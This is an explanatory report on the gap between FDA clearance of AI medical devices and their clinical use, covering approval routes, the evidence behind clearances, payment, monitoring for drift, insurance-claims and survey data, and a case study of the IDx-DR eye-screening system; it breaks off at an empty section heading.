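# The gap between regulatory clearance and clinical use of AI medical devices

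## How AI medical devices are authorized, paid for and watched

AI medical devices are products that use artificial intelligence to help detect, diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most of them analyze medical images. For example, one program marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and another moves a head scan with a possible bleed to the top of a radiologist's reading list. In the United States, a company generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells such a product. By September 2026, the FDA had granted more than 1,600 of these authorizations. Authorization does not show how many of these products doctors use or how well they work in ordinary care.

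### Which products count as devices

Under the legal definition in FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body by means other than chemical action or metabolism (which would make it a drug). Software can meet this definition. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* takes developers through a product one function at a time, because one program may include both a function that is a device, such as measuring a tumor, and one that is not, such as booking the follow-up visit.

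In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusion that matters most for AI concerns clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) includes alerts, reminders, order sets and diagnostic support in this broad category. A function is excluded if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyze medical images and that it serves a health professional who can independently check the basis of its recommendations. Image analysis software therefore cannot qualify, which is probably part of the reason radiology makes up so much of the agency's list. The exclusion also means that a hospital may use an AI system that the FDA has reviewed alongside one that it has not.

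An AI-enabled device is a medical device that uses AI for part of its function. The AI is nearly always machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of labeled scans, rather than following rules written by a programmer.

### The three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest, and the class largely determines the route to authorization. Some class I and most class II devices need a 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The comparison covers what the two devices are for and how they work, and does not by itself require a clinical trial.

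If a new kind of device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, supported by evidence for the device itself. Once the FDA grants the request, later applicants can use that device as their predicate. The third and strictest route, premarket approval, is for class III devices, which, according to FDA's *Step 3*, support or sustain life or are important in preventing impairment of health. The maker must show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials. The FDA "clears" a device through 510(k) and "approves" one only through premarket approval, though press reports and company brochures often use "FDA-approved" for devices authorized by any route.

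Each cleared device can serve as a predicate for the next, so a product that reaches the market in 2026 may have been cleared by comparison with one from 2022, which was itself compared with one from 2018. The review still involves real scrutiny. In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let makers that already held one clearance release similar detection, diagnosis and triage software without a new 510(k). The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had looked back over several years of clearances under one product code and found that its reviewers had put every submission on hold before clearing it. In each case the reasons included faults in how the maker had tested performance or in the results, and many of the makers had been through the process before. The FDA device center's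 news page, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a further Federal Register notice on September 16 about exempting these types of software.

### The FDA's list

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, last updated on September 4, 2026. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries. Of these, 1,553 (about 96%) came through the 510(k) route, which relies on equivalence to an earlier product. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76%), compared with 154 for cardiovascular devices and 76 for neurology. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the same total and dates the latest decision on the list to June 29, 2026.

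Most of the growth in authorizations is recent. A study of the list by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues found an average of 1.8 authorizations a year between 1995 and 2014 and 264 a year between 2023 and 2025. The radiology news site AuntMinnie covered the study in *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. By Mesko's count, the FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. It authorized another 181 in the first half of 2026.

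These totals are approximate. FDA staff find AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summary of each decision, or by the device's classification. FDA warns on the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it "is not a comprehensive resource". A device may be missing if its summary doesn't mention AI. Devices whose summaries are not yet public are added in later updates, so counts for past years keep rising. According to IntuitionLabs, the list held 691 devices in October 2023, but the September 2026 version shows 807 decisions from the same period. The list also excludes software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

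The list can also overstate the number of products, because each entry is one authorization and a product can have several. *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai's own account of its petition, describes companies filing new 510(k)s when they expand what their software can do, a practice Harrison.ai wanted to change. The Israeli company Aidoc, which has 31 radiology authorizations by IntuitionLabs' count, has obtained separate clearances for separate findings under the name BriefCase. Some entries are scanners or other equipment with AI inside rather than stand-alone programs. The figure of 1,614 is best read as a count of regulatory decisions rather than of distinct products that a hospital could buy today.

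### What a clearance file shows

One of those BriefCase clearances rested on evidence typical of a triage device. The software flags chest X-rays that may show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the test used 619 X-rays, 139 with the condition and 480 without. The software had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%, and it sent its notification in about 13 seconds.

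Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test passes. Neither number tells a radiologist how often an alarm is right. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 1,000 people, first where half of them have the disease and then where one in twenty does:

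| | 500 of 1,000 have the disease | 50 of 1,000 have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | about 32% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but in the second, healthy people so outnumber sick people that a 10% error rate among the healthy produces more alarms than all the sick people do. Makers commonly test on collections with far more disease than a clinic sees, because a collection with few positive cases gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. More than a fifth of the X-rays in the BriefCase test were positive, and about three in four alarms were correct. If only one X-ray in twenty showed a collapsed lung, with the same sensitivity and specificity, roughly 35% of alarms would be correct. A doctor who had read only the sensitivity and specificity would not expect that many false alarms.

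The BriefCase figures also describe the software alone, without a radiologist, as is usual. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covers the public summaries for 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorized by June 2024. Only 33 of them (5%) had been tested prospectively, meaning that researchers set up the study before collecting the cases. Another measure, testing with a person in the loop, applied to 56 (8%), although clinicians use most such devices as an aid to their own reading. The summaries included clinical testing of any kind for 208 devices (29%), and six devices had all three kinds of testing.

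A second team, which included the cardiologist George Siontis, examined 903 devices from every specialty and found a more favorable figure. According to Hayes (2025), *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, 505 of them (55.9%) had a clinical performance study at the time of authorization. But that total includes retrospective studies, which use stored cases and were the most common design. For nearly a quarter of the devices, the maker stated that it had done no such study, and for almost a fifth, the summary did not make clear whether one had been done. Fewer than a third of the studies reported any results by sex.

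Both teams worked from public summaries, and the FDA acknowledges that these omit most of what a maker submits. Some of the missing tests may therefore exist in the agency's files, but a hospital choosing between two products can't read them.

Even a complete 510(k) file need not contain evidence that patients do better. An accurate alarm helps a patient only if a clinician sees it and acts sooner or differently because of it, and if that change in treatment improves the patient's outcome. A test on stored X-rays doesn't examine any of these steps.

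### How many devices have trials behind them

The most recent attempt to count evidence of benefit is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) combined the FDA's list of devices with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology, as of December 5, 2025, and removed duplicates. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had results posted in the trial registry and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. The main measure in three trials was an outcome that patients would feel, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life. Most of the others measured accuracy or a similar stand-in. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people.

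The search method affects how to read these figures. A program collected trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and the researchers checked the matches by hand, then searched the medical database PubMed for papers citing those numbers. They also ran an automated PubMed search that combined device and company names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Linking by trial number works well for trials that the maker registered and cited in its application. It tends to miss trials that began after clearance or that a university hospital ran on its own, since neither would appear in the summary. Abulibdeh and colleagues say that they could not access some summaries in full and did not systematically search for unregistered studies.

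Abulibdeh and colleagues linked three of 1,059 radiology devices to registered trials, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues found prospective testing for 33 devices in a smaller and older set. A company can collect new cases without registering a trial, so a search for linked trials may miss many devices that were tested. The label "prospective" is a little loose, though, because the Sivakumar review's own breakdown classes four of its 34 trials as retrospective.

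Outcome trials may not suit every device. In the data of Sivakumar and colleagues, the product codes that makers used most often were for managing and processing images. A program that outlines an organ or cleans up a scan affects survival only indirectly, and nobody would normally run a mortality trial on it. The review also has no comparison group of ordinary devices, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortage of trials is peculiar to AI. The three devices are a minimum, found by one search method. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only about 2% of the list, which would still support the broad conclusion of Abulibdeh and colleagues that clearance has far outpaced evidence of benefit.

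### Who pays

Authorization of an AI device does not guarantee that insurers will pay for its use. American clinicians and hospitals bill insurers using codes, most of them from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association maintains. A few AI services have their own codes, so a clinic can charge for each use. For the rest, a hospital usually pays the vendor from its own budget and has to recover the cost in other ways, such as by reading scans faster or providing extra treatment to patients the software identifies.

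Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that payment rules reward clearance, because insurers cover authorized devices whether or not anyone has shown that they improve outcomes. That may be right for devices that have a payment code, but such codes seem to be rare. IntuitionLabs quotes a trade report that Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, had assigned payment to only about ten AI devices by mid-2024, when the FDA's list included roughly 900. Clearance therefore allowed most makers to sell their devices but did not bring them a steady income from insurers.

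Billing codes also let researchers track the use of AI services by counting the insurance claims that include those codes. These counts leave out any software that a hospital runs without a code, however often the hospital uses it.

### Why a device needs watching

Drift is a change in a device's performance over time because patients, equipment or medical practice have changed. It can make a device that performed well in its maker's test get worse, even if its software has not changed. Drift is easy to confuse with continued learning, in which a program changes based on the patients it sees. Much of the AI in radiology does not keep learning this way. The product code that radiology companies used most between 2021 and 2024 describes "nonadaptive" algorithms, which stay the same until the maker issues an update.

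Drift takes two forms. In the first, the patients or the images change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts using an emergency department tool on outpatients, who are younger and less often ill. Sensitivity may fall because the new images differ from the training data, and even if it holds, the positive predictive value will drop when the disease is rarer. In the second, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes. Hazy patches in both lungs pointed to one set of illnesses in 2019 and very often to COVID-19 a year later, but a model trained before the pandemic would still have associated them with the earlier illnesses.

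The first form is easier to detect. A hospital can compare this month's patients, scanners and alarm rates with last year's and notice a change before it knows whether accuracy has fallen. The second form can occur while all of these look normal. Detecting it requires comparing the device's output with the patients' eventual diagnoses, which may arrive months later, be held in another hospital's records, or never become available.

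Harrison.ai based its petition partly on the claim that radiologists readily notice detection software's mistakes because they look at the same images. The FDA rejected this claim. In the letter Carey describes, the agency replied that a patient's true disease state may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis, and that in breast screening a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of postmarket monitoring among the agency's reasons for continuing to review devices before they are sold.

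Postmarket surveillance is the collection and study of information about a device after it goes on sale. The FDA draws on recalls and on reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but Sivakumar and colleagues observe that it has historically left the responsibility for putting a device into practice to manufacturers and users. Whether anyone notices a fall in a device's performance therefore depends on monitoring capacity, which is the staff, data and authority needed to detect the fall and act on it. These are often split between the company and the hospital. The company has the engineers and can change the software, but it may never learn what happened to the patients. That information is in the hospital's records, and the hospital can switch the device off, but it may not employ anyone to compare the device's results with those records.

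### From authorization to use

Several steps separate the FDA's authorization of an AI medical device from its use in patient care, and news reports tend to conflate them. Authorization allows a company to sell the device for a stated use, but the company may delay selling it or never sell it. A hospital that buys the device then has to install it, which means connecting it to scanners and record systems and deciding who will see its output. Only after that does a clinician use it on a patient. An installed program can run on every scan or only a few, and its results can go unopened. Figures for one stage are therefore a poor guide to the next. For example, a hospital that reports having an AI tool may use it on ten patients a year or ten thousand.

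Warning time is the period between a system's first availability and its wide use, when people can still find problems before most patients are exposed to them. Four dates show whether anyone used that time. The first two are when the FDA authorized the system (or, for software that never went through the agency, when customers could first get it) and when it came into wide use. The others are when evidence of its performance appeared from people other than the maker, and when someone acted on that evidence by changing the software, restricting it, or no longer using or paying for it. If the independent evidence comes before wide use, hospitals can consider it when they buy. If it comes afterwards, they learn how well the system works from patients it has already been used on, and the time between the evidence and the response measures how long a known fault stays in place.

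The FDA publishes the exact date it authorizes a device, but it is much harder to determine when the device came into wide use. There is no agreed threshold for wide use, and the FDA's list doesn't include sales, installations or patient numbers, so researchers have had to estimate these figures from insurance claims and surveys of hospitals and doctors.

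## How many authorized devices are used: insurance claims and surveys

Insurance claims suggest that very few American patients receive care that involves an AI device, while surveys suggest that most radiology departments have one. Both can be true because a claim records a service billed for one patient, but a survey answer usually records only whether a department has an AI tool, regardless of how many patients it uses the tool on.

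### Billing codes made for AI

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) published the first national count of this kind, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, in the journal NEJM AI. They searched 11 billion claims dated between January 1, 2018 and June 1, 2023 for billing codes that meant a clinician had used AI. To identify these codes, they searched the American Medical Association's list of temporary codes for terms such as "machine learning", then looked in insurers' policy documents for the names of products. They included a code if the maker, an insurer or a news outlet described the product as using AI. They left out codes that clinicians also use for products without AI, and any code created before 2016.

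This left 32 codes covering 16 uses, at a time when the FDA had authorized more than 500 AI devices.

| Use | Example product | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | HeartFlow | 67,306 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye disease caused by diabetes) | LumineticsCore | 15,097 |
| Plaque in the coronary arteries | Cleerly | 4,459 |
| Liver MRI | LiverMultiScan | 2,428 |
| The other 12 uses together | | 2,220 |

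Only the top two uses had more than 10,000 claims. Three had one each, and two had none. All 16 together accounted for about 91,500 claims, or roughly one in every 120,000 that Wu and colleagues searched.

Some of these counts are low because the codes were new. Half of the 16 uses had codes that were about a year old or less. But the age of the codes doesn't explain every difference. The codes for eye disease, coronary plaque and liver MRI all took effect on the same day in January 2021, and by June 2023 eye disease had six times as many claims as liver MRI.

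The claims came from a commercial database that covers more than 210 million people, mostly under 65 and privately insured. Wu and colleagues estimate that it holds about 40% of all US claims, and they advise readers to look at growth and relative size rather than raw totals. The database probably misses much of the use of the leading product, which is for heart disease, because heart disease is more common in older people and most of them have Medicare.

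Use was also concentrated in certain places. Of 22,704 zip codes with a hospital or other health care institution, fewer than 10% had any AI claims. The share was 71% among zip codes with an academic hospital and 9% among those without one.

### Commercially insured adults

In a newer study, *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at patients rather than places. They used a different commercial database, with data through the end of 2023. Among 15,994,063 eligible adults, 8,272, or about one in 1,900, had received an AI service with its own billing code. Those patients accounted for 14,133 uses. Annual uses rose roughly twentyfold, from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023.

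HeartFlow's analysis made up 10,575 of the uses, or about three quarters. The other services on the researchers' list, including eye screening, together had about 3,600 uses over six years.

Among the patients who received AI services in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 62% were men, 89% lived in metropolitan areas, and 44% had a preferred provider plan, which lets members choose among many doctors, compared with 12% in the more restrictive health maintenance organizations. Without the same breakdown for the other 16 million adults, these figures don't show that men or members of preferred provider plans were more likely to receive an AI service.

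The number of uses may also be higher than the number of scans analyzed. HeartFlow's service had four codes during these years, and Wu and colleagues note that several codes can describe different parts of one procedure. Patients in the newer study averaged 1.7 uses each. Some will have had a second scan, but a hospital and a doctor may also have billed separately for a single scan.

### HeartFlow, the most billed AI service

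Doctors use HeartFlow's software for patients who may have a narrowed coronary artery, one of the vessels that supply the heart muscle. A CT scan can show the narrowing, but it is harder to tell from the scan how much the narrowing restricts blood flow. Traditionally, a cardiologist measures this invasively by threading a wire with a pressure sensor into the artery. The measurement, called fractional flow reserve, is the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it. A value of 1 means the narrowing has no effect, and 0.7 means pressure falls by 30% across it.

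HeartFlow estimates this ratio from the CT scan alone. The hospital sends the images to the company, whose software uses deep learning to help build a three-dimensional model of the arteries and then simulates blood flow through it. A HeartFlow technician runs the analysis off-site, and the doctor receives the result within a few hours.

Researchers disagree about when the FDA first authorized HeartFlow. Zink, Boone and colleagues give 2016 in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (2024), while Wu and colleagues give 2019. The first authorization must have come by 2018, because Medicare began paying for HeartFlow that year and pays only for devices the FDA has authorized. The FDA authorized the software through the De Novo route, according to *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024), a chapter in a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

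HeartFlow was the first AI software that Medicare paid for. Medicare normally pays hospitals nothing extra for a minor addition to an outpatient scan, which would have left them to cover the software's cost. It decided to pay for HeartFlow separately, partly because a company outside the hospital performs the analysis. By 2024 the rate was $997 in a hospital outpatient department and $903 in a doctor's office. Wu and colleagues found that the private insurer Anthem had negotiated similar rates in California and New York, with a median of about $910.

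Zink and colleagues counted every HeartFlow claim in traditional Medicare, the part that the government runs directly. Claims rose from 1,083 in 2018 to 12,363 in 2022, and the number of hospitals billing for it rose from 66 to 323. Among the 343 hospitals that billed for it at any point in those five years, the median hospital submitted 30 claims over the full period, and the busiest fifth submitted two thirds of the total.

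The hospitals that adopted HeartFlow had an average of 438 beds, compared with 241 at hospitals that had the same kind of CT scan available but did not bill for the software. The adopters were also more likely to be profitable. More than half of American acute care hospitals did not bill Medicare for the underlying CT scan, so they could not have used HeartFlow without first adding that service.

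These data can't show whether Medicare's payment caused the growth, because the billing codes date from 2018, the year payment began, and there is no earlier period to compare. Claims also can't show how many patients HeartFlow analyzed between its authorization and 2018.

Doctors had time to study the software before it was used on many patients. At least six years passed between its authorization and the 12,363 claims of 2022, and by 2021 heart specialists' guidelines listed the analysis as an appropriate test for some patients with chest pain. Researchers have also evaluated a national program that introduced CT-based flow analysis across a whole health system, and few AI devices have been studied this way. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* reports that patients had fewer invasive heart tests in the two years after their scans, with no significant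 difference in deaths. The software was already in wide use in that country, but the researchers could not rule out an increase in nonfatal heart attacks and called for longer follow-up.

### Medicare's other AI services

HeartFlow's growth was not typical of the AI services that Medicare covers. In 2022 Medicare offered hospital outpatient departments separate payment for seven software products. MedPAC reports 8,665 uses of HeartFlow that year, at a cost of $8.4 million. LiverMultiScan and Cleerly had fewer than 100 uses each and the other four had none, so separate payment was not enough to get hospitals to use a product.

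Having a rate does not guarantee payment either. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a study of claims that radiologists submitted to traditional Medicare for 23 AI services between 2018 and 2023. Medicare paid for 39,535 of 83,392 services, and about nine in ten of those it paid for were HeartFlow analyses. It paid for 28% of the 1,507 services submitted in 2018 and 32% of the 53,586 submitted in 2023. The claims data did not include the reasons for refusal.

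Estimates of use in 2023 could therefore differ threefold depending on whether researchers count submitted or paid claims. Neither count is clearly correct, because a refused claim may be for an analysis that a doctor ordered and read, or it may be a billing mistake.

The largest Medicare total comes from the consultancy Manatt and includes Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that the number of people receiving AI services that have their own billing codes rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023. Annual claims and similar records rose from 4,135 to 157,956 over the same period.

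Much of that increase may have come from a single research project. Almost 40,000 people had a claim for AI analysis of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The billing code took effect in January 2023, so all of these claims date from that year, when these patients would have made up more than a third of all recipients. Manatt links the claims to a probable clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic, which is based in Minnesota. That state had nearly 13,000 recipients per million Medicare members in 2023, while Vermont had 136. If Manatt is right, this part of the growth might have disappeared from the claims when the trial ended.

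### Claims from 2024 and 2025

More recent figures come from a company that sells data on health care prices. Pajerowski (2026), in *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, tracked 48 billing codes for 21 groups of AI services in a national sample of claims. The number of patients per month rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. Monthly spending rose from $1.6 million to a high of $6.3 million in October 2025.

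Use was therefore still growing quickly, although some of the codes were introduced during this period and would have added claims even if nobody had changed how they practiced. The post does not give the sample size, so these numbers cannot be converted into a share of patients or compared directly with the earlier studies.

Pajerowski also compared how many providers could bill for these services with how many did. By March 2026, more than 234,000 provider organizations had a price for at least one of the services in their contracts with four large insurance networks. In the claims sample, only about 1,000 providers a month billed for any of them. The sample covers only part of the country, so the true gap is smaller than these numbers imply, but partial coverage is unlikely to account for a difference of more than 200 to one. A price in a contract means that the insurer has agreed what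 it would pay, but the provider may never have bought the software.

### What claims leave out

Billing codes cover a small and unrepresentative part of the FDA's list. *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2023) reports that Medicare had considered only eight of more than 200 authorized radiology programs over the previous five years and agreed to pay for six. Most devices on the list are for radiology, but the most-billed services are a heart test and an eye test.

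Wu and colleagues explain that radiology is largely missing from their data because hospitals usually bill for an ordinary scan under the same code whether or not AI helps a radiologist read it. The code for mammography with computer assistance, for example, covers both recent AI and much older software. HeartFlow's analysis had no equivalent without AI, so it needed a new code, which made its use easy to count.

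Other products don't appear separately in insurance claims because they come as part of something else. Some X-ray machines have AI built in, and electronic health record companies include predictive models in their subscriptions. Hospitals testing a product may not charge for it, and some patients pay for AI themselves, so claims don't include those uses either.

Medicare also pays for a few products without relying on these codes, through a temporary supplement to its fixed payment for a hospital stay. MedPAC counted 98,000 uses of one stroke alert under this arrangement in fiscal year 2022. That is about eleven times the number of HeartFlow analyses in hospital outpatient departments that year, but the stroke alert does not appear in the NEJM AI study. The study can therefore show which separately coded services clinicians bill for most and how fast their use grew, but its totals are a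 poor measure of overall AI device use.

### What departments report

Surveys can detect tools that hospitals never bill for. In the most complete one, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, the lead doctor of each UK radiology department answered questions about staffing and technology, beginning in September 2025. Three quarters of departments were using AI. The college's statement on the results, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, gives the previous year's figure as 69%.

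Every department responded, so the usual worry that enthusiasts are more likely to answer does not apply. The definition of AI is a bigger problem. The 75% includes departments that use AI for any purpose, and some of those purposes don't involve a medical device:

| Purpose | Share of UK departments using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% |
| Acquiring images | 41% |
| Moving urgent scans up the list | 26% |
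| Staff rotas | 13% |
| Referrals and appointments | 12% |
| Drafting reports | 11% |

The 58% for interpreting images is closer to the share that use the kind of software on the FDA's list, but it doesn't measure how many scans the software analyzes. AI for image acquisition may be more common than the table shows, because it is often built into the scanner and the Royal College of Radiologists warns that staff may not notice it.

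In the same census, 73% of departments using AI to interpret images said the tools had not changed radiologists' workload, 13% said they had reduced it and 15% said they had increased it. One radiologist described having to check an AI tool's readings of stroke scans, often deciding they were wrong, and then having to explain this in the report. Workload would change little if a tool ran on only a few scans, or if it ran on many but saved no time on each, so these figures don't measure how heavily departments use the tools.

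*Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of responding departments in the United States used AI. These departments, which specialize in images of the brain and spine, used it mainly for stroke. They reported little effect on workload and raised concerns about accuracy and false alarms. The survey results fit the Medicare data better than the 81% might suggest, because the studies of billing codes leave out stroke software.

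The 81% is harder to generalize than the British figure because it covers one specialty in which AI products are common, and departments that use AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. A survey of American radiation oncology staff had the same problem. Of its 80 respondents, 85% used AI, and the *ROECSG report* attributes this high figure partly to recruitment through professional meetings and mailing lists, which tend to reach people who are already interested.

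Dutch data suggest how large this effect could be. For *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (2023), van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a contact at each of the country's 69 hospital organizations every spring from 2020 to 2022. Of the 33 organizations that replied in 2022, 23 (70%) were using AI. The national figure would be between 33%, if none of the other 36 used AI, and 86%, if all of them did.

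### How both pictures can be true

Even for one product in one set of records, the share of hospitals using it can be much higher than the share of patients receiving it. Zink and colleagues found that among hospitals that billed Medicare for the CT scan HeartFlow requires, 17% had also billed for HeartFlow at least once. But only 2.2% of patients who had that scan for diagnosis received the HeartFlow analysis. Some of this difference is expected because not every patient who has the scan needs an estimate of blood flow. The rest arises because a hospital counts as a user after a single claim.

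A survey that asks only whether a hospital uses AI does not distinguish occasional use from frequent use. Half of the 343 hospitals that used HeartFlow billed Medicare for it 30 times or fewer in five years, yet each could truthfully give the same answer as a hospital that billed for hundreds of analyses. If most departments own one or two tools and use them on a narrow group of patients, surveys will show AI in use nearly everywhere even though most patients never encounter it.

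However, claims studies probably underestimate the use of AI devices by a wide margin, because most radiology products lack their own billing codes. A department might run an alert on every head scan without creating a single claim that mentions AI, in which case the survey would be closer to the truth. The available data don't show how common this is.

The comparison also mixes British and American data. British hospitals don't bill under American codes, so the Royal College's 75% can't be checked against claims, and the American survey covers only neuroradiology. A fairer test would be to ask a group of American hospitals which tools they use and then count how many of their patients those tools analyzed.

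### Counting the devices themselves

None of these studies counts how many of the FDA's authorized AI devices are on sale, how many their makers have withdrawn, or how many are in routine use at hospitals. The Dutch survey comes closest, but it covers only the Netherlands. In 2022, the departments that replied were using 34 products in 68 installations, up from 7 products in 19 installations two years earlier. That averages two installations per product, so many products were probably in only one or two of these departments. Van Leeuwen and colleagues could get these numbers because they asked for each product's name and checked it against a public catalogue of radiology AI sold in Europe.

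An American count would first require matching the FDA's entries to products, since one product can have several authorizations. Makers would then need to report when they first sold each product and, where relevant, when they stopped selling or supporting it. That would separate the devices a hospital can buy from those that are on the FDA's list but not for sale.

Measuring routine use would take more detailed records. For each product, researchers would need the number of hospitals running it, the number of patients it analyzed each month, and the number of patients who could have benefited. The last figure is needed because 500 analyses a year might cover every suitable patient at a small hospital but only a tiny fraction at a large one. For software that sends alerts, researchers would also want to know how often clinicians opened them. They would have to set a threshold for routine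 use, such as regular use at ten or more hospitals, and publish the results at several thresholds to show how much the choice matters.

Much of this information already exists. HeartFlow analyzes every scan itself, so it must know how many it has processed and for which hospitals. Other software that runs on a company's servers can keep similar records, while programs installed in a hospital may store them only on the hospital's system. But the information is hard to get, because companies rarely share where and when clinicians use their products after authorization, according to Wu and colleagues.

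## Two devices authorized in 2018: diabetic eye screening and stroke alerts

In February 2018, the FDA authorized software from Viz.ai that alerts stroke specialists to a possible blocked artery in the brain. In April, it authorized IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician looking at the image. Both took the De Novo route because neither had an equivalent on the market, and Medicare later paid for both. The stroke alert was in wide use within about four years. IDx-DR went on sale with stronger evidence, but by 2023, fewer than one in 1,000 people with diabetes in a large set of American health records had received an AI eye exam of any brand.

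### How IDx-DR makes a diagnosis

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes can cause to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but patients often notice nothing until it is advanced. The American Diabetes Association recommends that people with type 2 diabetes have an eye exam every one to two years. Only about 60% of people with diabetes have one each year, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge*. The usual exam requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist, who widens the pupils with drops to see the retina.

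IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic do the exam during an ordinary visit. A staff member seats the patient at a retinal camera in a dim room and takes two pictures of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The software checks whether the pictures are clear enough to analyze and, if they are, returns a result within minutes. The American version reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, and the clinic refers anyone who does to a specialist. If the pictures are too poor, the software gives no diagnosis, and staff can retake them, widen the patient's pupils or refer the patient anyway.

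The system is called autonomous because no clinician has to check the images before the patient gets the result. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx), sells it as LumineticsCore. The FDA authorized it for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

The company tested IDx-DR on 900 patients in primary care and compared its results with expert grading at an image reading center. According to a University of Iowa account (2018), the reading center reached a diagnosis for 852 participants, and the software produced a result for 819 of them (96%). It flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87%, and gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of about 90%. Of its 238 positive results, 73% were correct.

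This was unusually good evidence for an AI device because the company collected the cases prospectively, in the kind of clinic that would buy the product, and counted the patients whose images were unusable. In June 2018, a University of Iowa diabetes clinic became the first in the country to use the system on its patients.

### Payment for eye exams

Professional bodies supported the exam before Medicare had a national rate for it. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the American Diabetes Association first endorsed autonomous AI for eye exams in its 2020 standards of care. That year, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which grades health plans, began counting AI exams toward its measure of how many people with diabetes have their eyes checked.

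A billing code for the exam took effect in January 2021. The American Medical Association's payment committee had recommended that Medicare count $25 per exam for the software as a direct cost. MedPAC explains that Medicare refused because it treated the fee as general overhead, like other software. At first, Medicare's regional contractors set the price, and Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening* reports that the American Academy of Ophthalmology objected to how low it was. Medicare then set a national rate of $45.36 in 2021, and Manatt put the 2023 rate at $45.75. Private insurers paid more, with a median negotiated rate of $127.81.

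A suitable camera can cost up to $20,000, according to KFF Health News. At the Medicare rate, a clinic would need about 440 exams to recover that cost, even if the software and staff time were free. If the software cost $25 per exam, as the committee assumed, the clinic would need almost 1,000 exams at the Medicare rate or about 195 at the median private rate. These are rough estimates because the companies don't disclose their prices, but a small practice with mostly Medicare patients would probably struggle to profit from exam payments alone.

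Some clinics earn more from the exam through insurance contracts, many of which reward a health system when enough of its patients receive recommended care. *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI* (Abramoff, Dai and Zou, 2024) says that many providers use AI eye exams mainly to raise the quality scores that determine these rewards, and do not bill for the exam. It says some report earning up to ten times the normal fee per patient, but that figure comes from a private message from one California clinic. Michael Abramoff, the first author, is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics. The rewards are also uncertain. Under one Medicare program, a health system has to get at least 80% of its patients with diabetes examined, so moving from 40% to 70% would typically earn it nothing.

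### How far AI eye exams have spread

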